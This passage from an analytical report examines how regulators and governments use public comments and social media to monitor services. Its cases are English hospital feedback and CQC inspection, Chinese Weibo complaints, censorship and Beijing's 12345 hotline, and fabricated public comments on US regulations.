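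### Why tweets alone found so little

Two earlier attempts to measure hospital quality from Twitter had disappointing results. In the first, researchers collected 198,499 tweets sent to English hospitals in 2012 and 2013 and read 1,000 of them. Only 11% of those they read were about the quality of care, while 39% were about fundraising. More than 20,000 of the collected tweets mentioned Piers Morgan, a television presenter who raised money for children's hospitals.

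Software scored all the tweets, whatever their subject. A hospital's share of positive tweets correlated at 0.14 with its result in the national inpatient survey and at 0.15 with its death rate. Neither correlation was statistically different from zero, though the second, if real, would mean that hospitals with higher death rates tended to receive a larger share of positive tweets. The reported *p*-values imply that the study compared only about 60 hospitals, so the true correlation with the survey could have been as high as 0.4.

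Irrelevant tweets can easily hide a real decline in sentiment about care. If 11% of a hospital's tweets are about care, and the positive share of those falls from 77% to 57%, the positive share of all its tweets falls by only 2.2 percentage points (0.11 × 20), which happy tweets about one popular charity run could cancel out.

American researchers used a classifier to select 34,725 tweets about patients' experiences from 404,065 sent to US hospitals. Among the 297 hospitals with at least 50 such tweets, sentiment was unrelated to national patient survey results after the researchers adjusted for differences such as size and region. Hospitals with more positive tweets tended to have fewer unplanned readmissions, as expected, but the correlation of −0.215 accounts for less than 5% of the variation.

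The filter was also worse in use than in testing, where its precision was 82%. When people later sorted a sample of the tweets it had selected, they agreed on how to classify 7,511, of which 3,633 were not about patients' experiences. Nearly half of the sentiment score may therefore have come from tweets on other subjects.

Griffiths and Leaver expected pooling sources to improve their results. They told Medical Xpress (2017) that it helps to reduce "the obvious problem of bias" in relying on one source such as Twitter. In Britain, half of Twitter's users were under 35 and most were relatively well off, while Facebook's were older and more often poorer. Pooling can bring in more kinds of patients, but the biases cancel only if they run in opposite directions and each source has the right weight. The study doesn't report how well each source would have done alone, so readers can't tell from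 it whether pooling helped.

A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone who writes on a feedback site is describing care. *Online patient feedback as a measure of quality in primary care* (Boylan, Turk and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,396 NHS Choices reviews of 70 family doctors' practices in Oxfordshire with the national GP survey and a short NHS questionnaire. The reviews correlated moderately with both, so a single site can be useful if it collects comments that describe care.

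It also matters what the comments are compared with. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) asks whether a service is caring and responsive as well as safe and effective, and patients can judge much of that. CQC says patients' experiences are now required evidence in its assessments, so comments and ratings may agree partly because inspectors listen to the same patients. Griffiths and Leaver acknowledge that inspectors may give patient satisfaction too much weight. They also suggest that bad management may cause both rude staff and poor treatment, which would make complaints about rudeness a useful warning. But of the 518 tweets about care that both researchers labelled, only 13 concerned safety, so the agreement between comments and ratings is weak evidence that patients can detect dangerous surgery.

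### Choosing where to look and grading a hospital

CQC can use comment scores to decide which hospitals to look at first only if low-scoring hospitals are worse on average. Grading a hospital by its comments would require the score to be accurate for that particular hospital.

The study's figures allow a test of the second use. Suppose CQC had passed every hospital and trust (a group of one or more hospitals) with an above-average score and failed the rest. Inspectors gave one of the two lower ratings to 147 of the 236 that would have passed. The results would have matched the inspectors' judgement 59% of the time, while failing every hospital and trust would have matched it 72% of the time. A stricter pass mark would hardly help, since even a hospital with 4.5 stars is slightly more likely than not to get one of the two lower ratings.

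Chance alone makes a single hospital's score unreliable. In the year to February 2017, NHS Choices and Facebook supplied about 39,800 usable comments. Spread evenly over 245 hospitals, that is about 40 each per 90 days. If most people give either one star or five, the standard deviation might be 1.5, and the margin of error would be

1.96 × 1.5 / √40 ≈ 0.46 stars.

With the minimum of ten comments it would be 0.93, so a hospital that deserves a 4 could easily score 3.2 or 4.8. If such an error sends inspectors to a good hospital, they lose some days but discover the mistake. If CQC published the unchecked score as a grade, patients might avoid a good hospital or trust a bad one.

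Public grades would also give hospitals a stronger reason to influence the score. Griffiths and Leaver argue that the volume of comments makes this hard, but an individual hospital has few. If a hospital with 40 comments averaging 3.5 stars persuaded 20 happy patients to post genuine five-star reviews, its average would rise to 4.0.

This case therefore supports the claim that a score can be good enough for choosing which hospitals to inspect but not for grading them, provided that CQC keeps visiting hospitals with high scores or too few comments, including some picked at random. Otherwise the 16 Inadequate hospitals outside the lowest 80 might wait years for an inspection, and CQC would never learn whether high scores still meant good care.

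Somebody would also have to read the comments, because a report of a wrong dose counts no more towards the average than a complaint about a rude receptionist. The same is true of the South African scores.

### What the regulator has done since

In 2017 the two researchers were discussing their system with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), according to Medical Xpress, but CQC does not seem to have adopted it. CQC's *Risk Categorisation*, a public record from March 2026, describes a different method. Every month, CQC rates the risk of about 46,000 services as Medium, High or Very High. Inspectors use these categories only to decide where to go first, and can override them. CQC does not share the categories outside the organisation.

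The data behind the categories include whistleblower alerts and comments from CQC's own feedback form, but the record does not mention Facebook, Twitter or outside review sites. Even the comments on the form apparently don't affect the category of many hospital services. CQC has risk models for social care, family doctors, independent healthcare and emergency care. For other services, it uses only rules about the last rating and how old that rating is. An NHS surgical service rated Good would stay at Medium for six years, however bad its comments became, unless an inspector stepped in. CQC says it compares its categories with later inspection results, but the record doesn't include the findings.

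The Care Quality Commission still badly needs a way to choose which services to assess. Its *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* reports 9,646 completed assessments by late August 2026, about 17 months after the count began. If each covered one of the 46,000 services, assessing them all would take nearly seven years at that pace.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) feedback form has one advantage over public reviews, which is that staff can contact people who leave their details and ask for more information, as CQC's *Give feedback on care* explains. But in an internal review, *Listening, learning, responding to concerns*, CQC admitted that it could not confidently report how many concerns the public had raised or what it had done about them. It also collected no demographic information about the people who raised them, so it could not tell whose experiences were missing.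 CQC changed the form in January 2026.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) has not announced that it uses language models on patients' comments to choose which hospitals to inspect. In *Care Quality Commission*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Dalton (2025) said that CQC was developing a predictive risk model for social care, trying to make better use of unstructured data and testing chatbots. By March 2026 a machine-learning model for choosing care homes to inspect was still not in use. The AI tests described in CQC's *Quarterly update* (2026) were for automating manual tasks and transcribing conversations, and 30 inspectors were due to try note-taking tools. In August CQC was still exploring how AI could support its decisions.

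The UK government has put more emphasis on hospital records. In 2025 it announced software that would search hospital databases for patterns of deaths, injuries and abuse, and CQC would then send inspectors. The first part looks for unusually high rates of stillbirth, newborn death and brain injury in maternity units. Such records cover serious harm that few patients tweet about, but they can't show whether a midwife ignored a mother's worries.

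Hospitals can also analyse comments themselves in near real time with the help of Imperial College London's *Scale, Spread and Embed patient experience tool*, which uses language software. Patient Safety Learning's *Analysing hospital responses to patient-reported safety incidents online using large language models* summarises a study in which a language model classified hospitals' replies to safety incidents that patients had described online. The model could reliably identify whether a hospital had engaged with the patient, but the results were inconclusive on whether it could detect that the hospital had learned anything. If a hospital promised in its reply to retrain staff, an inspector would still have to check the training records to confirm that it had.

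## Online complaints and local government in China

China's central government has to find out which of the country's 2,869 counties are badly run. This is harder than the English hospital regulator's task because local officials control the local press and the administration that reports to their superiors. Voters also can't remove those officials in competitive elections. Public complaints are one of the few sources of information that local officials don't fully control, so even a government that restricts speech has a reason to allow them.

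### Strikes and corruption on Weibo

Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, found far more of these complaints than they had expected. They studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and estimate that these make up about 95% of everything published there. A company had downloaded posts by the most-followed users at least daily and posts by the least-followed users weekly. Earlier research found that 90% of deletions happened within a day, so the weekly downloads must have missed many censored posts.

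The researchers used keywords to find posts about four kinds of event: violent conflicts with the authorities, protests, strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations. They read 1,000 posts of each kind to see how many were about such events. They also took 545 large events reported by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington, and counted the posts from each event's area on the day before it.

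| | Posts with keywords | On topic, per 1,000 read | About a coming event, per 1,000 read | Local posts the day before an event | Local posts on a day without an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 382,232 | 398 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Protests | 2,526,325 | 317 | 2 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Strikes | 1,348,964 | 312 | 5 | 48.1 | 2.5 |
| Anti-Japanese demonstrations | 2,506,944 | 504 | 9 | 924.6 | 4.5 |

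More than two thirds of the "strike" posts were about something else. "Computer" and "cell phone" were among the words most typical of the "strike" posts, presumably because people also say a broken machine has gone on strike. Even so, the number of posts rose sharply before real events. To check whether misdated posts explained the rise, Qin and colleagues looked at 253 coal mine accidents, which nobody could have announced in advance, and found no rise the day before.

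Some of the advance signal may come from strikes that had begun before their listed dates, and the coal mine check doesn't rule this out. A strike can last for days, and among the posts that the researchers read, 178 were about a strike in progress and only five about a coming one.

Qin and colleagues then tested a very crude alarm. It flagged a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, whenever anyone there wrote a single post containing a keyword. One day ahead, it caught 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations and 115 of 130 strikes, a recall of 98% and 88%. But to catch the strikes, it flagged 104,241 of 346,020 combinations of prefecture and day:

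precision = 115 / 104,241 = 0.11%

That is one listed strike for every 906 alarms. Flagging the same number of days at random would have caught about 39 strikes, so the posts contained useful information. But checking the alarms would take a lot of work. The researchers spent two hours on the 100 cases with the most strike posts. At that rate, checking every alarm for the whole country over three years would take about 2,080 hours, or one person's working year. They also found 14 strikes that were missing from their list, so the true precision is somewhat higher.

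Governments acted on such warnings. In May 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government made that Saturday and Sunday working days and required students to be in school, and only a few hundred people turned up. More than 10,000 joined a similar protest in Kunming on the same day. The Chengdu authorities had found the plans of people who intended to take part, whereas the Dutch unrest indicator mostly followed the news.

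The central government can also use social media posts to watch its own officials. Qin and colleagues found 5.3 million posts with words such as "embezzlement" and "bribe". From a sample of 1,000, they estimated that about 668,000 of these discussed a specific case before the government had acted on it. They then compared 200 officials who were later charged with corruption with 480 officials in similar jobs nearby who were not. Between two and seven months before the charge, both groups were mentioned in similar numbers of posts, but the charged officials were mentioned in an average of 3.9 posts with corruption words, compared with 0.4 for the others. There was already a smaller gap, 4.7 against 1.8, 12 to 23 months before the charge.

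These averages make the signal look stronger than it would be in practice. If the central government had investigated every official in this sample with at least one corruption post, it would have investigated 192 people, of whom 67 were later charged.

precision = 67 / 192 = 35%

recall = 67 / 200 = 34%

Picking officials at random from the sample would give a precision of 29%, because the researchers included so many who were charged. The rule also flagged 125 of the 480 uncharged officials, or 26%. If only 1% of all officials were going to be charged, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1.3%, barely better than the 1% from picking at random. The number of posts seems more informative than whether there are any. Since 133 of the charged officials had none, the other 67 must have averaged about 12 each. A rule that started with the officials accused most often would probably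 do better.

A corruption charge is also an imperfect test of whether the posts were true. The party may charge officials who have lost political support and allow, or even plant, posts against them beforehand. Qin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the case of Bo Xilai, a senior politician who fell from power in 2012. They found neither a build-up of corruption stories before his fall nor selective deletion of posts that supported him, but one case can't show whether it happened in the other 199. Some uncharged officials may also have been corrupt, in which case these figures understate the posts' accuracy.

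### Which requests get an answer

Officials who read complaints still have to decide which ones to answer. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested what influences that decision by posting requests on the official web forums of 2,103 counties. Every request came from a fictional man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had a sick mother and a son at school to support. Their residential committee had told them they were not eligible for Dibao, a minimum-income benefit, so he asked the county for help.

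Some counties received only this request. In others, the researchers added one of three statements. In the first, he wrote that people around him had the same problem and that, if the county couldn't help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In the second, he wrote that he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In the third, he described himself as a long-standing, loyal member of the Communist Party. The researchers randomly assigned the four versions to the counties within each prefecture and checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

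The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the reply gave real information about how to get the benefit.

| Version | Requests posted | Any reply | Reply visible to the public | Direct information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 519 | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 531 | 40% | 26% | 23% |
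| Claim of party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. Threatening to go to higher officials raised it by eight points, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two. Expressing loyalty to the party raised it by four points, which chance could also explain. The effect of hinting at collective action is striking because the hint was so mild. Most people who commented on the design beforehand had expected it to make no detectable difference.

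Officials replied differently to the two threats. They made 76% of their replies public when the writer hinted at collective action, compared with 66% when he made a plain request and 64% when he threatened to tell their superiors. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is the easiest way to reach a whole group of discontented people, while a private one keeps bad news from spreading. More than a third of the extra replies prompted by the threat to tell superiors merely put the writer off, for example by saying his message lacked detail.

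All four versions described the same hardship, so officials were partly responding to the trouble a person might cause. A poor widow who knows nobody in the same position can't credibly write that she and her neighbours will act together. If everyone learned which sentence works, officials could no longer use it to tell where a protest was likely.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of collective action. Officials may fear that unrest will damage their careers, or they may want to avoid the work and lost income it causes them, regardless of what their superiors think. If the career explanation is right, oversight from above makes officials responsive. The response to the second threat, to tell officials' superiors, supports this explanation, because the threat would have little effect if officials didn't fear their superiors.

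The experiment measured written replies, so it is not known whether a real family would have received the money. The researchers deceived the officials and never told them afterwards. They argue that a debriefing would have taken up more staff time and might have made staff suspicious of genuine applicants. To limit the burden on staff, the researchers asked only for information, on a subject that the forums routinely handle.

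### Posts that disappear and posts that nobody writes

Anyone who measures grievances from Chinese posts sees only the posts that censors have left online. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to download posts from 1,382 websites before censors, who read posts largely by hand, got to them. The software then checked repeatedly which posts had gone. In the first half of 2011 they collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, mostly from blogs and forums, and analysed 127,283 of them. Censors had removed about 13%.

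The researchers identified 87 surges in posts and the event behind each. When an event might bring people together offline, such as a protest or the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, censors removed about 80% of both the posts that criticised the state and those that supported it. For policies and news, such as the one-child policy and food prices, they removed about 10% of both. They heavily censored a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had set off panic buying after the Fukushima nuclear accident, although it had nothing to do with politics. But they left up a post that called the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, "a city government without justice".

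Such deletions can hide a grievance even when they leave the balance between critics and supporters unchanged. Suppose a city's residents write 4,000 posts in an ordinary week: 1,000 positive, 1,000 negative and 2,000 neutral. The net sentiment score is therefore 0. The next week, a protest adds 1,000 posts: 100 positive, 800 negative and 100 neutral. Censors then remove 80% of the protest posts and 10% of the others.

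Before deletion: (1,100 − 1,800) / 5,000 = −0.14

After deletion: (920 − 1,060) / 3,800 = −0.04

An ordinary week would have left 3,600 posts online, so an outside researcher would see an increase of only 200 posts instead of 1,000.

If one protest post in five survives, counting each survivor five times corrects for the deletions only if the survivors resemble the deleted posts. King and colleagues found that they usually don't. Most of the posts left online during a protest-related surge merely happened to contain the same keywords, so multiplying them would add irrelevant posts and recover almost nothing about the protest.

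Deletion hides posts from the public and from researchers, but the censors have already read them, so the government can still use the information. Self-censorship hides grievances from the government too. King and colleagues could not measure self-censorship or the effects of arrests, threats and filters that block posts before they appear. They think the government is probably most interested in the discussions they couldn't observe. An agency in the United States could also miss grievances if people stopped criticising it because they knew it was reading their posts.

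Qin and colleagues scored Chinese leaders and offices by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones in social media posts that mentioned them. Hu Jintao, China's president for most of the period, scored +1.16 and his successor, Xi Jinping, scored +0.88, while county party secretaries scored −0.88 and village party secretaries −1.40. People may well think better of distant leaders than of the officials they deal with. But they may also be afraid to attack the president, or censors may delete the attacks, and either could produce the same pattern of scores.

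Official accounts further complicate comparisons between provinces. Qin and colleagues estimate that 600,000 accounts belonged to government offices, state media or public organisations, and that these wrote about 4% of posts on politics and economics. The researchers believe these accounts mainly published propaganda. The share of such accounts ranged from 2.5% in Guangdong to 6% in Ningxia and Gansu, and tended to be higher where censors deleted more posts (a correlation of 0.7).

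It is hard to tell how far people censored themselves. Users who wrote about protests or corruption went on posting about as long as others did, which suggests that the authorities did not punish them on a large scale, but this comparison leaves out people who were too afraid to write about these subjects. The data also end in 2013, soon after the government began requiring users to give platforms their real names, so they are weak evidence about what people dare to write in 2026. Even then, censors may not have tolerated criticism as a general rule. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the explanation based on collective action with research concluding that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

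Local officials can also withhold complaints from their superiors. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) gained access to messages between a Chinese monitoring agency and the higher officials it reported to. According to Stanford News (2018), they found that city officials were less likely to pass on online accusations of misconduct, such as embezzlement or violence, than complaints about pollution or education. The local administration was therefore filtering complaints about corruption, the kind for which the central government most needs an outside source.

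### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Much of the current system for handling complaints works through 12345, the government services hotline in Beijing and many other Chinese cities. Beijing merged its separate hotlines into 12345 in 2019 and now also accepts text, photographs and videos through an app. Legal Daily's *走进北京12345热线大厅 感受接诉即办的数智与温度* (2026) reports 25.8 million requests in 2025, about 1.2 for each of the city's 21 million residents.

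*AI and multilingual services empower Beijing's 12345 hotline* (China Daily, 2026) describes a call about noise from a building site, which a reporter listened to. While the operator typed, an AI assistant looked up the relevant guidance and the questions to ask, wrote a summary and recommended who should handle the case. When the call ended, the system produced a work order and sent it to the subdistrict office. A voice agent called Jingjing can also take a request without an operator. One operator told the newspaper that an order takes him about five minutes with these tools.

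Neither article gives the share of orders that go to the right department, which matters more than the time spent typing. Research from elsewhere suggests that people also find this sorting hard. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) describes a government agency that receives appeals in Russian, where experts found that individual staff chose the correct type of appeal only 67% of the time. The researchers compared five classifiers on 10,000 appeals and installed the second-best, which could run on the agency's own computers. Most of the remaining errors came from categories that overlap by law, so a better model would help less than clearer categories. The agency also retrains the classifier on staff corrections, which could teach it their mistakes, much as Indian Railways' altered records could mislead a model trained on them.

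Citizens' complaints often lack the details an inspector needs, so some aren't ready to send to anyone. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models in environmental law enforcement, includes deciding whether a complaint is specific enough for an inspector to check. The model must extract the time, the place, who is responsible, what they did and what harm it caused. It must also judge how reliable the source is and list what is missing.

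Beijing also uses the requests to find problems that affect many people. Legal Daily describes more than 30 sets of labels for subjects such as city maintenance and welfare, as well as daily reports, weekly analyses, monthly bulletins and an annual review. Under a scheme called "one topic a month", the city has tackled more than 70 recurring problems and issued more than 500 supporting policies.

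Officials report that they now resolve over 97% of requests and satisfy over 97% of callers. *One number, and the city answers* (Tao and Peng, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that barely half of calls left the caller satisfied in the early years. The articles don't explain whom the city surveys, how many people respond or whether the satisfaction rate leaves out unresolved complaints, as the rate advertised by India's national portal did. A 97% rate also makes it hard to tell which departments are doing badly.

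Individual cases are more convincing because anyone can check them. Tao and Peng describe Shahe subway station, where about 10,000 bicycles used to block the surrounding roads at peak times. As complaints piled up, the local government tried 11 solutions that failed before opening a four-storey bicycle park in March 2026. Readers can visit to see whether the roads are clear, but the account comes from a state magazine, which is unlikely to choose a case that ended in failure.

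### Answering callers and preventing crowds

Those who see the system as responsive can point to such repairs and to the growth in requests from 7 million in 2019 to 25.8 million in 2025. People would be unlikely to keep calling a number that never helped them, although the increase could have other causes, as in India. A visiting Argentine scholar told the state newspaper Global Times that the hotline was "like a real democracy" (Shen, 2026, in *Beijing's 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance*). The comparison overlooks the fact that callers can't vote out officials who neglect a street and decide not to listen to complaints.

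Those who see monitoring as control can point to Chengdu, where the authorities used posts to shrink a protest and left the grievance about the plant unanswered. Tolerating public complaints is also risky for the government. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that, despite strict censorship, social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from one city to another between 2009 and 2017. A hotline gives the government the information it would have got from Weibo without helping people with the same complaint find each other. If a thousand people call about the same factory, only the city knows how many called.

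Officials can also use social media to change what people think. Pan argues in China Leadership Monitor that social media is crucial to the party's ability to "guide" opinion because people turn to it in a crisis to seek help and air grievances.

In the county experiment, which tested one kind of request, counties answered 32% of requests that contained no threat and 42% of those that hinted at collective action. This suggests that about three quarters of the replies in the second group would have come anyway, and about a quarter came because of the hint. Fear of unrest may also lie behind some of the replies that would have come anyway, so it probably explains at least a quarter of the total in that group.

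Beijing could run a similar test on its own records. Many calls about one broken pipe may mean that more homes are without water, which is a good reason to fix it first. But a family's right to Dibao doesn't depend on how many neighbours have called. If families with the same income and circumstances get an answer sooner where many others are complaining, officials are responding to the risk of a crowd. The city would also need to check what happens to complaints about officials, and give that job to someone who doesn't work for them.

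## Fabricated public comments on US regulations

While Chinese censors hide real grievances by deleting posts, companies in the United States have sent officials complaints in the names of people who never made them. The best-documented cases come from dockets, not social media. A docket is the public file in which a federal agency collects comments on a rule it proposes, and the agency must take those comments into account. Dockets are useful evidence for anyone who monitors social media posts because a comment usually includes a name and contact details, so investigators can ask that person whether they sent it.

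### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received a record 22 million comments on the proposal. In 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

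| Who produced the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | 8.5 million | Repeal the rules |
| One 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Keep the rules |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Keep the rules |

That leaves about 4.2 million comments that may have been genuine. The fake ones on the two sides nearly balanced, but they could still have distorted a count badly. Suppose that nine in ten of the genuine commenters wanted to keep the rules. Counting supporters as positive and opponents as negative, the net score would be

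genuine comments only: (3.78 − 0.42) / 4.2 = +0.80

all comments: (3.78 + 9.3 − 0.42 − 8.5) / 22 = +0.19

An official who trusted the second figure would see a divided public where the first shows strong support.

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Law&Crime, most of the comments were supposed to come from people signing up for marketing offers, such as discounted children's films or trials of "male enhancement" products, who would see a request to join the campaign beside the offer. Nearly all the lead generators skipped the request and invented the answers.

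BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traces one chain of contractors from Broadband for America, through a political consultancy and one other company, to LCX, a small advertising firm that was supposed to find commenters. LCX said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. Another fake comment used the name of a man from Nassau County, New York, who had been dead for seven years.

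James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Six lead generators agreed to pay about $5 million in total. One of them, Lead ID, had fabricated responses for 1.5 million people in this proceeding alone. Lead ID and its owner paid $30,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which works out to two cents per response. Several of the firms had done similar work elsewhere. LCX, for example, fabricated about 900,000 comments for proceedings at the Environmental Protection Agency and the agency that manages offshore energy.

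The FCC repealed the rules, but Pai had opposed them from the start and would probably have repealed them without the comments. James's evidence is much stronger on who made the comments than on whether they changed anything.

### How the fraud came to light

The first evidence of fabrication came from the text of the comments. The data scientist Jeff Kao found at least 1.3 million comments that looked different but came from a single template, according to Inverse's *Fake net neutrality remarks*. Such a template offers several wordings for each phrase, so one with ten phrases and four wordings for each can produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different comments. Two of these comments share about a quarter of their wordings on average and make the same points in the same order, so software that groups similar texts can find them.

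Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) reports that one project emailed people named in the docket and found that nearly all the comments for repeal in its samples were fake and nearly all those for the existing rules were real. The second result is misleading, because James's figures show that 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules. These often used invented names and addresses, so the project couldn't reach their supposed writers by email as it could people whose identities a company had stolen. The project did note that such comments existed. The Attorney General's office also published a website where people could search the docket for their own names and report misuse, as Pullen (2017) describes.

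None of this could prove who had paid, so James's office obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, along with planning documents, bank records and invoices, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*. A department that monitors social media posts has only the text and perhaps an account name, so it would have to detect a campaign with the weakest of the evidence that investigators had in 2017.

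### The emails against Southern California's air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas furnace or water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected them by seven votes to five.

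Public records and district staff confirm that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology, reports that the public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

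Whether AI wrote the emails is disputed. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, calls the comments AI-generated, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

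Whether the people named had agreed to the emails matters more. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, a response from one in 25 would have produced 20,000 genuine emails. But the district's staff found several messages from one CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people, and an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the people named, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

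Those three answers justify an investigation, but they can't show how common the problem was. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who discover an unfamiliar letter in their name have more reason to reply than people who remember sending it. To get 100 replies at the same response rate, the district would have to contact about 3,440 people.

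Some opposition clearly arose independently of the platform. About 250 people joined the board meeting online or in person, and many spoke against the rules, mostly because of the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. South Coast AQMD (2025) published a file of 66 opposing messages, including a detailed complaint about poor public outreach and a short one, partly in capitals, about the power grid. The file does not show whether any of the messages came through CiviClick.

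### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made "a massive difference", but in a sponsored article, where he had good reason to exaggerate. The result would have been different if two members had voted the other way, but no public record shows that the emails persuaded two members.

The members had other reasons to vote no. The day before the meeting, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the rules passed, and LAist reports that some members cited this threat as one of their reasons. In Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), directors who sat on the air board credited "more than 250 people" who spoke against the rules. If these are the same 250 who joined the meeting, the directors misread a crowd of real people,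 counting some who had come to argue for the rules as opponents.

The emails would have been poor evidence of public opinion even if every one was genuine and from a different resident, because only about one resident in 850 would have sent one.

Lawmakers and campaigners asked the state's Attorney General to investigate, but Takemura reported in spring 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 emails against a rule on gas water heaters came from a software company that the Bay Area Council, an advocacy group, had paid. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, though the council did not say what the money was for. The agency's staff noted local opposition and recommended a year's delay. In North Carolina,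 two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several US communities have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

### How few posts it takes to move a score

Posts are easier to fabricate than comments in one respect, because a docket entry needs a plausible name and address, whereas many social networks let people write under any name. An agency that suspects a post is fake may therefore have nobody to contact to check it. A score that counts posts also gives the most influence to whoever posts the most, which already favours the few real users who write a large share of what appears online.

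The number of fake posts needed to improve a net sentiment score follows from its definition. Suppose *N* genuine posts have a score of *s*, and somebody wants to raise it to *t* by adding *k* positive posts. The new score is (*sN* + *k*) / (*N* + *k*). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *N*(*t* − *s*) / (1 − *t*).

In the hypothetical Hong Kong example, where 200 posts about water scored −0.40 in one day, 80 positive posts would bring the score to zero. They would cost about $40 at the 2017 price of a fake comment. A company could similarly buy negative posts to make a rival's service or a regulation look hated.

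Because *k* is proportional to *N*, scores based on few posts are the easiest to manipulate. A small town's water department is an easier target than a national ministry, and a topic with about a hundred posts in Setswana is easier than one with thousands in English. In these cases officials also have the least other information to compare the score with.

At a repair desk where staff read individual complaints, fake praise won't hide a real report of a burst pipe, but fake complaints can waste staff time. Reading 20,000 of them at a minute each would take 333 hours.

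### Fake, automated and organised comments

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a study by Steven Balla and colleagues that The Living Library summarises, distinguishes three types of comment: the same text sent by many people in a campaign, comments under the names of people who did not submit them, and comments that software generates. These can overlap, but only the second type necessarily deceives the reader about who is speaking. A tenant who signs a union's form letter means what it says, and someone who writes poor English may ask a chatbot to describe a real leak.

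Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would therefore not reliably identify fabricated posts. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 posts are fabricated using a language model, and that 10% of the 8,000 genuine writers also used one. The detector would flag 2,800 posts, including 800 from real people, so 71% of the flagged posts would be fabricated. If the fabricators had instead copied a template written by a person, as in 2017, the detector would miss all 2,000 fabricated posts and flag only the 800 genuine ones.

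Fabricated comments are also becoming harder to identify from their text. Shortly after James published her findings, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the 2017 fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. A current language model can write each complaint from scratch, with a different street, family and spelling mistake, instead of relying on a template with four wordings per phrase. In 2026, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* warned city planners that generated feedback can distort their online consultations too.

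California's Senate Bill 1159 specifies that AI systems and robots are not "persons" who can take part in public meetings or request records. It passed both houses with no votes against and became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026). Two civil liberties groups objected that it created barriers for the public without doing much about fraud, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Assembly's committee proposed an amendment to protect people who use AI to help them take part. Weinberg supports the law but acknowledges that agencies still need a way to tell, at scale, which comments come from people.

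### What each defence costs

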